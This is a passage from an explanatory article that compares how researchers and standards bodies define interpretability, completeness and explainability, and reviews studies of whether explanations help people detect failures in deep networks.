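# Explainability, interpretability and completeness in explanations of deep learning failures

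## Deep networks, how they fail, and what it is to explain a failure

Deep learning is a method of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. The resulting programs, called deep neural networks, recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. They also make mistakes, and the people who build, use or regulate them often need to know why. An explanation of a mistake is an account of why the system produced that output, given in words, pictures, rules or a simpler model. Such an account can be easy to understand (interpretability), describe accurately and broadly what the system does (completeness), or do both and also hold up under questions and audit (explainability). *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), a survey from MIT, draws roughly this distinction.

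### Training for a score

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers go in (for a photograph, the values of its pixels), pass through layers of simple units called neurons, and come out as another set of numbers. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine the output for each input. Training, rather than a programmer, sets their values.

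In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described how to train a system to sort pictures of houses, cars, people and pets. The developers collect a large set of pictures and label each with its category. The network takes in a picture and outputs one score per category. Before training, the right category is unlikely to have the highest score. A formula called the objective function measures the distance between the network's scores and the scores the developers want. The training algorithm reduces that distance by adjusting the network's weights, which LeCun and colleagues compare to knobs.

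A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a photograph shows a husky, and the network outputs 0.7 for "wolf" and 0.3 for "husky". The developers wanted 0 and 1. One simple error measure adds up the squared differences:

E = (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98

For every weight w, the algorithm calculates how a tiny change in w would change E, then moves w a short step in the direction that lowers E. The new weight is w − η(∂E/∂w), where η sets the size of the step. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.4 after the step, the error has fallen to 0.72. The algorithm repeats this over a very large number of pictures. Gilpin (2020), in slides that share the title *Explaining Explanations* with the survey, summarized the process as two instructions to the middle of the network, to "do more" of what it did when the answer was right and "do less" of it when the answer was wrong.

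The error depends only on the outputs, so any weights that produce good scores will do, whatever the network computes along the way. The argument that building for accuracy alone makes failures hard to diagnose is based on this fact. The score is also only a stand-in for what people want. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the example of a language model whose training may reward it for predicting the next word in a text, which only partly overlaps with its developers' aim of a product that gives accurate and helpful information.

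### Why people call the result a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they do not understand. The name is a little misleading for a neural network, because anyone who has the file can print every weight and rerun every step of the calculation. The network is still hard to understand because it has so many weights and none of them is labelled with a meaning. A weight has only a position and a value, while a variable in an ordinary program usually has a name that a programmer chose.

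ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 5×10⁷ weights and other learned parameters and carries out about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations to classify one picture, according to Gilpin and colleagues. Reading one parameter per second without stopping would take about 19 months, and checking the operations for a single picture at the same pace would take more than 300 years. Gilpin and colleagues point out that the complete listing would be a perfectly accurate explanation of the output, but useless to someone who wants to know why the network classified a husky as a wolf.

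Networks for this task quickly grew deeper as they improved. Gilpin lists 8 layers and 84.7% accuracy for AlexNet in 2012, and 152 layers and 95.6% accuracy for a version of ResNet four years later. Current general-purpose models are far larger, with billions or trillions of parameters. They spread information across many neurons, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour. Bengio and colleagues conclude that researchers still cannot reliably explain why these models produce particular outputs. They add that the techniques for explaining outputs rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

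### Single failures and patterns of failure

A failure is an output or action that departs from what people meant the system to do. The training score captures that purpose only in part, so a network can score very well and still fail. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) note in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* that a wrong answer on a reasoning test may come from weak reasoning, but also from a formatting mistake, a miscalculation or an error in the test data. If the test data is wrong, the system may not have failed at all.

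Explaining one wrong output is different from explaining a pattern of them. To study this kind of problem, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

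The classifier therefore labelled one husky in the snow as a wolf. An explanation of that output only has to cover that photograph, where the snowy patches raised the score for "wolf". The rule that snow means wolf is a much broader claim, and it explains correct answers as well as mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues put together ten photographs, of which the classifier got eight right and two wrong, using the same rule for all ten. Someone who looked only at the errors would find a husky labelled as a wolf and a wolf labelled as a husky, which look like opposite mistakes. Explaining one photograph does not establish the rule, because snow might have mattered only in that picture, so more photographs are needed to test it.

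The patterns are harder to see in language models, because their wrong answers take so many forms. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 test datasets. They had a language model compare each wrong answer with the reference answer, if there was one, and with correct answers from other models, then find the first major error and give it a short label. They then used a language model to group the labels into 17 categories. Logical reasoning errors were the most common, followed by answers that left out something the question required.

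Such a catalogue helps a developer decide where to look. But its categories describe errors in the text, and each error could have several causes inside the network. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* that all analysis limited to inputs and outputs has this problem, because the same mistake can arise when a model gives too little weight to a relevant word or too much to an irrelevant one.

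### Why this, and why this rather than the right answer

A good answer to "Why did the network output this?" can be a bad answer to "Why did it output this rather than the right answer?" Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology and found that most authors take why-questions to be contrastive, with the form "Why P rather than Q?" Here P (the fact) is what happened and Q (the foil) is what the person asking had expected. People often leave the foil unstated. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

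A contrast can also make explaining easier. Suppose a program labels a picture of an arthropod as a beetle. A full explanation of the label would have to include every feature it depends on, but the animal's six legs are enough to explain why the program chose "beetle" rather than "spider".

Some philosophers deny that every why-question has an implicit foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions are about a plain fact and need an unbroken causal chain as an answer. On their account, people tend to ask these questions out of curiosity and to ask contrastive ones when something unexpected has happened. For failures the dispute may not matter much, since a failure is usually unexpected and the correct output is an obvious foil. Van Bouwel and Weber's scheme also covers two other contrasts that an engineer would recognise. An engineer might ask why the network mislabelled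 this photograph when it labelled a similar one correctly, or why it now mislabels a photograph that it used to label correctly.

An explanation can help show why a network chose a label without answering the contrastive question of why it chose that label over another. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues ran Google's Inception network on a picture of an acoustic guitar. The network scored "electric guitar" highest, at 0.32, with "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. Their method identified the fretboard as the reason for "electric guitar", and they took this as a sign that the network was not behaving unreasonably. The fretboard helps explain why the network arrived at a guitar. But acoustic guitars have fretboards too, and the method explains each label separately, so it remains unclear why "electric guitar" scored higher than "acoustic guitar".

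Tan and colleagues build the contrast into the calculation. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), and it gives each candidate a score, its logit. Tan and colleagues take the difference between the logit of the wrong token and that of a correct alternative:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong) − ℓ(right)

A difference of 1 means the model gives the wrong token about 2.7 times the probability of the right one. The method divides this difference among the words of the prompt, according to how much each word shifted the model towards one token or the other.

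In one case, the prompt asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, with no commas. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, began with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would have obeyed the instruction. If we ask why it wrote a comma, the answer is only that a comma often follows a phrase like that. The contrastive question, why it wrote a comma rather than "and", has a more useful answer. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against writing a comma in the small model, but it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

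This approach requires a definite right answer to compare with the wrong one, which many failures lack. Tan and colleagues kept only failures in which substituting the alternative token returned the answer to a correct path and the two logits differed by more than 1. Between 17% and 41% of failures qualified, depending on the test. Even among those, a substantial share of the errors in mathematics remained unexplained.

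### Three kinds of explanation

Gilpin and colleagues sort methods for explaining deep networks by what the methods explain. Some explain how a network processes an input, some explain how it represents information, and some are part of systems designed to produce explanations of their own behavior.

An explanation of processing answers the question "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?" Nobody can follow 10¹⁰ operations, so these methods have to reduce them to something smaller. A proxy model is one way to do it: a simpler model that imitates the network and that people can read. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the guitar and the husky, builds a proxy for one input at a time. It divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the network's score for each copy. It then fits a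 simple formula to the results:

score ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and each w is the influence of that patch. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fitting, and most of the w's must be zero so that the person reading the result only has to consider a few patches (ten, for the guitar). For the husky in the snow, the result is a picture that highlights the snowy patches. The formula approximates the network only for pictures close to the original.

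A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most affected the output, without using a substitute model. The most direct way to make one is to cover part of the picture, run the network again, note how far the score drops, and repeat for every other part. If covering the snow lowers the score for "wolf", the map marks the snow. A quicker way, which requires access to the weights, is to calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score.

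An explanation of representation describes what information the network contains. Gilpin and colleagues compare it to explaining a program's data structures, whereas an explanation of processing is more like explaining what happened on one run. There is less to examine in representation than in processing, because ResNet's billions of operations pass through only about 100 layers, each of which computes between 64 and 2,048 channels of information per pixel. Researchers can study a whole layer, for instance by testing whether its output helps to tell bird species apart when the network was trained to recognise everyday objects. They can also study a single unit, as in network dissection, which measures how well the unit picks out the regions of an image that contain a given object, part, texture or colour. Or they can test whether a direction, meaning a particular combination of units, matches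 a concept that people have a name for. Applied to a classifier like the one for wolves and huskies, such a method might find a direction that represents snow. Further tests would be needed to show whether that direction decided any particular answer.

Self-explaining systems produce, as part of their normal operation, something a person can read. Some use an attention mechanism that assigns weights to different parts of the input, and the weights map the information that passes through the network. Others are trained on explanations that people wrote, and they generate a sentence beginning with "because". Gilpin gives the example of a self-driving car. The system recommends that the car veer and slow down because it is going too fast to stop suddenly and its laser sensor, though not its camera system, gives strong evidence of an object moving across the street.

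## How the three properties are defined

Gilpin and colleagues define interpretability and completeness in a way that distinguishes explanations that are impossible to read from explanations that are wrong. An explanation can have one fault without the other.

### Gilpin and colleagues' definitions

The goal of interpretability is to describe the inside of a system in a way that people can understand. Success depends on the reader's knowledge, abilities and biases, since the description has to be simple enough for them and use words they understand. For the classifier that labelled a husky as a wolf, almost anyone can understand the explanation "the snow raised the score for wolf". An engineer might learn more from a chart of how strongly each neuron responded, but most people would learn nothing from it.

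The goal of completeness is to describe the system's operation accurately. One explanation is more complete than another if it lets people predict the system's behaviour in more situations. The rule that the system labels animals in snow as wolves is therefore more complete than an explanation that covers only the one husky photograph.

Gilpin and colleagues call a printout of every parameter and operation in the network a perfectly complete explanation. Someone could in principle use it to work out the network's output for any picture. But it explains nothing to a person, since the word "snow" appears nowhere in it. The printout also leaves out the training photographs, so it omits the fact that every wolf in them had snow behind it, which is probably what an engineer would most like to know.

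Gilpin and colleagues argue that interpretability alone is not enough for people to trust a black box. They want explainable models, which can summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, gain users' trust or give insight into the causes of decisions. These models must be complete as well as interpretable, and able to defend their actions, give relevant answers to questions and be audited.

Every explainable model is interpretable, because explainability requires interpretability, but an interpretable model may not be explainable. For example, a classifier might print "pointed ears and a grey coat" under every picture it labels as a wolf. Anyone can understand this description, but if the label depends on snow, the description is inaccurate and does not help people predict the next label. It also could not explain why a brown dog in the snow got the same label.

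The definition of explainability is imprecise in places. It mentions gaining users' trust, but people can trust an explanation that is wrong. Gilpin and colleagues cite Herman's warning that human judges prefer simple descriptions, so relying on their approval can lead to systems that are persuasive rather than transparent. They consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations, and worse to optimise the description to hide undesirable features. They are less specific about what counts as defending an action or how many questions a system has to answer.

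### Four ways to evaluate an explanation

Gilpin and colleagues found that most researchers evaluate their explanations in one of four ways:

1. They compare the explanation with the original model. A proxy model produces outputs of its own, so researchers can measure how closely these match the network's.
2. They measure completeness on a substitute task. A saliency map does not predict labels, but researchers can check whether a map made by a quicker method agrees with the results of covering each part of the picture in turn.
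3. They check whether the explanation reveals a known bias. In one experiment, researchers trained several versions of a network on pictures with the name of the class printed on top. The printed name was more reliable in some versions of the data than in others, so some networks came to depend on the text and others did not. A good method for detecting concepts should tell these networks apart.
4. They ask people. Participants can judge whether an explanation seems reasonable, use it to predict what the network will do, or use it to spot a biased model.

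The right way to evaluate an explanation depends on what it explains. For explanations of processing, Gilpin and colleagues suggest comparing the explanation with the model or using a substitute task. For explanations of representation, they suggest a substitute task or a test for bias. For systems that explain themselves, they suggest human evaluation or a test for bias.

The test for bias is the closest to investigating a failure. Researchers know the cause in advance because they plant it, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they used training images with snow behind every wolf. But researchers can only plant biases they have thought of.

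Whether an explanation seems reasonable is a poor test of whether it correctly explains a failure. The true explanation of a mistake often sounds unreasonable because the system did something unreasonable. Gilpin and colleagues note that when a self-explaining system gives an odd explanation, it may have processed the information badly, or it may have processed it well and described it badly. A system can also give a sensible explanation for a decision that followed from senseless rules.

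### Truth and coverage

The definition of completeness combines accuracy and coverage. An accurate description contains nothing false, while one with greater coverage leaves less out and so lets people anticipate behaviour in more situations. An explanation can be strong on one and weak on the other.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, provide a simple case of an explanation that is true but partial. Their example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that 3 gives 3 and −3 also gives 3. One explanation of its behaviour is that for positive inputs the output equals the input:

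f(x) = x, for x > 0

This explanation is true and simpler than the full rule. But it does not cover negative numbers, so it does not help someone who wants to know why −3 gave 3. It also becomes false if somebody repeats it without the condition "for x > 0".

The same network can illustrate an explanation that is broad but false. Suppose it has two neurons. One outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, the other outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds them together:

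output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose someone explains that the network squares the number and takes the square root. Because √(x²) equals the absolute value of x, this explanation predicts the right output for every input and so has perfect coverage, even though the network never squares anything.

The difference matters for repairs, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict outputs. If the weight on the second neuron drops from 1 to 0.9, the network gives 2.7 for −3. An engineer who believed the square-root explanation would look for a fault in a step that does not exist. The true description points to the neuron that handles negative numbers and correctly implies that positive numbers are unaffected.

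*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites Lakkaraju and Bastani's observation that an explanation can reproduce a black box's predictions and still mislead people. Suppose a lender's network rejects applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and a proxy model reproduces its decisions using income, because income and neighbourhood are correlated in the lender's data. An auditor who read the proxy would wrongly conclude that the network judged people by income.

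A later paper with the same first author, *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019), says that a complete explanation should be "true to the model". This definition no longer mentions the number of situations. The paper gives the example of a simple linear model fitted to a network's inputs and outputs, which provides a nice explanation but does not truly represent the network's internal concepts and decisions.

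Phillips and colleagues quote Weller's comparison of a faithful explanation to the oath to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". "The whole truth" requires coverage and "nothing but the truth" rules out falsehood, properties that Kulesza and colleagues had already named completeness and soundness. No readable explanation of a large network can be complete, but the omissions do less harm if the explanation specifies where it applies. A false explanation is more dangerous, although truth also comes in degrees, since many useful explanations are approximations.

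### Other vocabularies

Other researchers and standards bodies use the same words differently. Lipton (2016) reviewed papers on interpretability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and concluded that the word had no agreed meaning, although researchers often used it as if it were a technical term. He found two main ideas behind it, transparency and post-hoc explanation.

Transparency means that people understand how the model works, and Lipton divides it into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can go through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training method, for instance well enough to prove that it will converge to a single solution.

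Models usually called interpretable do not always do better at these levels. A very deep decision tree can be harder to simulate than a small neural network. In a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, the weights may look meaningful but change with which inputs the model includes. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immune systems.

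A post-hoc explanation gives useful information about a model without necessarily showing how it works. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the moves in a game and a second model explained the strategy in words. The researchers trained the second model to imitate human players' explanations, so its output could sound plausible without describing how the first model chose its moves. Such an explanation would count as a form of interpretability in Lipton's survey but would fail Gilpin and colleagues' test of completeness.

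Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They use "incompleteness" to mean a gap in the statement of the problem, not in the explanation. For example, a developer cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and a medical system may aim to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Explanations help people notice the effects of such gaps. The wolf classifier's training also had a gap, because it rewarded correct labels without specifying that they should depend on the animal.

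On this view, some systems need no explanations, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long experience has shown that people can rely on the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the sorting of post by postal code as an example. Where people do need explanations, they propose three kinds of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. It gives the strongest evidence and costs the most.
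- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that do not require experts. Participants might predict a model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change in the input to produce a different output.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as the size of a decision tree, ideally after experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

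Phillips and colleagues set out four principles in a report for NIST. The "explanation" principle requires only that a system give some evidence or reasons, whether or not these are correct or intelligible. "Meaningful" requires that the intended audience understand them, and "explanation accuracy" requires that they correctly reflect how the system produced its output. Phillips and colleagues relate these last two to Gilpin and colleagues' interpretability and completeness.

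Explanation accuracy also mixes whether an explanation is true with how much it covers. Phillips and colleagues discuss the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which explains in two words why people should act. They say some measures would rate its accuracy low because it leaves out the reason for the warning. Nothing in the alert is false, so the low rating would be for missing detail.

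The fourth principle, "knowledge limits", has no counterpart in Gilpin and colleagues' definitions. It requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. For example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. The principle is meant to prevent some failures, though Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on how to test for it.

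In the newer technical specification TS 6254, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) define explainability as the property that enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. They note that some people call this interpretability and use "explainability" for something else, but they do not make the distinction themselves. In their vocabulary, an "explanation" is the result of expressing reasons in a way people can understand, and an "interpretation" is the result of a person understanding them. They also define "behavioural accuracy" as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions, a measure on which the square-root explanation would score perfectly.

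In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes interpretability from explainability and argues for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. In her usage, an interpretable model is one that people can understand directly, while explaining means adding a separate account of a model they cannot understand.

| Source | Term for what people can understand | Term for accuracy about the system | Main difference in usage |
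|---|---|---|---|
| Gilpin and colleagues | Interpretability | Completeness, which combines truth and coverage | Explainability requires both, and the capacity to answer questions and undergo an audit |
| Lipton | Interpretability, which includes transparency | No separate term | Post-hoc explanations count even if they do not show how the model works |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretability | No separate term | "Incompleteness" is a gap in the statement of the problem |
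| Rudin | Interpretable model | No separate term needed, because the model is its own explanation | "Explaining" means adding an account to a black box |
| Phillips and colleagues | Meaningful | Explanation accuracy | An "explanation" need not be correct or intelligible; knowledge limits are a separate principle |
| ISO/IEC | Explainability | Behavioural accuracy, for matching decisions | Explainability and interpretability are not separate properties |

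Researchers still have no standard theory that would settle the matter. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) expresses the problem as a condition added to ordinary training:

minimise L(f(z; θ), y) over θ, such that f is "interpretable" for h

Here f is the model, z is its input and θ is its parameters. L measures the error between the model's output and the correct answer y, and h is the person or other party who must understand the model. The first half of the expression describes how developers already train networks. The second half is still in quotation marks because the formal conditions that make a model interpretable remain an open question. The paper proposes a formal theory of those conditions.

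### Are neural networks already explainable?

Erasmus and colleagues argue that networks are already explainable in the ordinary scientific sense, and that researchers in the field confuse explaining something with understanding it. They reject the common view that a network becomes less explainable as it becomes more complex.

Philosophers of science have proposed at least four accounts of explanation. In the deductive account, which Hempel and Oppenheim set out in 1948, people explain an event by deducing it from a law and the facts of the case. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals (the law) and someone has brought a magnet close (the fact). In the statistical account, the law only makes the event probable. In the causal account, people explain an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led to it. In the mechanistic account,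 they identify the parts that produced it and what each part did.

Erasmus and colleagues apply all four kinds of explanation to a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to rate breast density in mammograms. A deductive explanation of one rating would list the image's pixel values, the network's structure and all its weights, and the rule that the image goes into the class with the highest probability. The rating follows from these premises. A causal explanation would describe the signals that pass between the layers, and a mechanistic one would describe the neurons and layers and their activities. The statistical explanation covers the network's accuracy rather than a single rating. Details of its training, which used 41,479 mammograms, make it probable that its ratings will match those of experts, as 90% of them did in clinical use.

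They argue that complexity does not undermine any of these explanations. Suppose that an output x follows from a law L and some facts E. If we replace L with a long list of more detailed laws, L₁ to Lₙ, which together imply L, then x still follows. The longer version therefore still explains x, although it is harder to read.

Understanding is different because it depends partly on the person. Erasmus and colleagues adopt the view that to understand something, people need an explanation and must also grasp that explanation, which complexity can prevent. People therefore lack an interpretation, which Erasmus and colleagues define as something one does to an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. LIME is an example, because it narrows the question to one input and replaces the network with a simple approximation.

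Some philosophers object that an explanation succeeds only if it gives its audience understanding. By that standard, a list of weights would explain nothing to a radiologist. Erasmus and colleagues reply that if understanding requires an explanation, it does not follow that an explanation always brings understanding. This is correct but does not refute the objection, because their opponents can agree that understanding requires an explanation and still hold, for other reasons, that a good explanation must be understood.

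The disagreement with Gilpin and colleagues is mainly about whether "explainable" should describe the network before or after someone has made the explanation easier to understand. Both groups accept that a full list of the parameters is an explanation and that people cannot use it.

The ordinary scientific sense of explanation sets a low standard for explaining failures. A deduction from the weights explains a wrong rating in the same way as a right one, without showing which weights were responsible for the mistake. Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant premises make an explanation worse, but still count the result as an explanation. The statistical account is less able to explain errors. Facts that make correct ratings probable can explain why the network is usually right, but do little to explain why it was wrong about a particular patient.

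### What the words change when a system fails

According to ISO/IEC, one purpose of explainability is to identify the causes of an incorrect decision. But under their definitions, an explanation can express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale has to identify causes that affected the decision, while a justification only has to give information that would be sufficient to choose the decision, whether or not the system used it.

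For the husky that the classifier labelled as a wolf, a justification could be "it has pointed ears and a grey coat, like a wolf", while the rationale is the snow. A developer given the justification might collect more photographs of huskies to teach the network the finer differences between the animals. If all the new photographs were taken indoors, the network could learn to label them correctly and still call the next husky in the snow a wolf. A supplier could answer a request for "an explanation" with either a justification or a rationale, so an investigator who needs the cause should ask for the rationale.

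Phillips and colleagues separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's answer was right. Investigators of a failure start with a wrong answer and look for an accurate explanation of it. People who confuse the two kinds of accuracy may reject "because of the snow" as a bad explanation when it accurately explains a bad decision. They may also accept a false explanation of a correct decision and miss a fault that has not yet caused an error.

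The choice of words also affects how much accuracy different people can expect. ISO/IEC note that an explanation for end users can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. A rejected loan applicant may benefit more from hearing that another $1,000 a month in income would have changed the decision (an example from Gilpin, Testart and colleagues) than from a description of the network. But that explanation does not establish that income was the only reason for the refusal, or that the network treated the applicant properly. An applicant who wants to challenge the decision, or a regulator who wants to know whether the same fault has harmed others, needs an explanation that is true of the network and states which other cases it covers.

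## Interpretability, and whether people can use an explanation to catch an error

Interpretability depends on whether people understand an explanation, and nobody can observe understanding directly. Researchers therefore study what people do with explanations, especially whether explanations help them catch errors. The results are mixed and often disappointing.

### The explanation and its reader

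Phillips and colleagues note that what people find meaningful depends on their purpose and changes as they gain experience with a system. The same chart of neuron responses may mean nothing to an engineer in her first week with a classifier and a good deal a year later. Examining an explanation is therefore not enough to measure its interpretability. Length and complexity matter only through their effects on people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews an experiment with 100 participants in which larger explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied.

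Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, call interpretability a latent property, meaning one that nobody can set or measure directly. They conclude that it should be judged by users' behaviour rather than the designer's intuition. A designer can change the number of inputs a model uses or let people see its workings, and an experimenter can then measure how well people predict the model's output or how often they correct its mistakes. A single change may make a model easier to predict but its mistakes harder to notice.

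### What researchers ask people to do

In the common test, called forward simulation, people predict a system's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict how the system would respond to a specified change in the input. For the classifier that labelled a husky as a wolf, an experimenter could show someone the photograph and the label, then ask what the label would be if the dog stood on grass. Someone who understood that the classifier relied on the snow would answer "husky".

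People can predict a wrong output without realising that it is wrong, so simulation does not show whether they can catch errors. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two designs that test this, both used earlier by Ribeiro and colleagues. In the first, participants see the predictions and explanations of a model with a bug that the researchers know about, and try to identify the wrong reasons behind the predictions. A comparison group sees only the predictions. In the second, participants choose between two models with similar test scores, only one of which has a bug. Researchers can also ask people to choose a repair.

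These tests work only if participants need the explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that people who can check an answer themselves may ignore the explanation, in which case the experiment measures their own knowledge.

Few papers on explainable AI test explanations with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a method, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with human participants.

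Asking people whether they understand an explanation is easier than testing whether they can use it, but their answers can be wrong. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, describe an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand a model because they have received an explanation of it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) tested "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. An invented example is "the system chose this option because it was the best one". People with placebic explanations had an average error of 3.05, slightly worse than the 2.87 of people with no explanation, while people whose explanations gave them something to act on averaged 2.52. The three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice session, so a satisfaction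 survey would not have revealed the difference in error.

### Transparent models and large mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, to test the common expectation that users who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a linear model. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot. Another used eight features. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw a black box. All participants saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

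For each apartment in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g is the participant's guess at it and p is the participant's own estimate of the price, the two main measures are:

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − p|

A small simulation error means that the participant could predict the model's output. A small deviation from the model's prediction is good on ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than the participants, but people should deviate when the model badly overprices an apartment. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction.

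The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. They also reported more confidence in the model than people with the eight-feature black box did, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. However, they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a model's weights corrected its predicted price less than people with a black box did. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

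In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the earlier results. The weights may have given people so much information that they overlooked the odd layout. Or people who could predict the model well may have anchored on its inflated price because they had just entered a similar figure as their guess.

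The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guess to remove that anchor. Participants who saw the weights still corrected the model's predictions for the unusual apartments less than participants with a black box did. But when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people made larger corrections and the two groups no longer differed significantly. This supports the overload explanation, although the experiment did not measure attention directly.

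The participants were members of the public and the model was far simpler than a deep network, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the weights on the screen were the whole model, so the explanation was complete and accurate as well as easy to understand, and it still did not help participants notice a large mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who were looking for failures rather than pricing apartments, had used the same weights to design the unusual apartments. The large weight on bathrooms showed them where the model would fail.

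### Bugs that researchers planted

Nobody can read a deep network's weights in this way, so people depend on saliency maps and other explanations made after training. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted bugs in networks to see whether such explanations would reveal them. They trained one network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could then sort pictures of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, even when they contained no animals. The saliency maps did highlight the backgrounds.

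Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the breed that the model had assigned to each and saliency maps from three methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 when the model was sound, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds did not highlight what they had expected, but some recommended it anyway.

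Participants were firmer about the other bugs. They gave a model trained on wrongly labelled pictures median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, and also rejected models with accidentally reset weights and models facing breeds they had not learned. But they mostly did so because they could see that the labels were wrong, and the maps had little influence. The maps could hardly have helped them find the mislabelled training pictures, because a picture's map looked much the same whether the network had learned it with the right label or the wrong one.

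An explanation matters most when a model's labels look right but the reasons for them are wrong, as when the model relied on backgrounds. Participants were least certain in that case. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the labels because they know what dogs look like. It is unclear what people would do in a task they knew nothing about.

The later study, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people need to know what to look for. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to two groups and warned only one of them about possible spurious signals. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model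 before. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, with the help of one of three methods or none:

- SmoothGrad makes a saliency map by averaging the maps of many slightly altered copies of a picture.
- TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept that somebody has chosen in advance, such as stripes.
- Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on an output.

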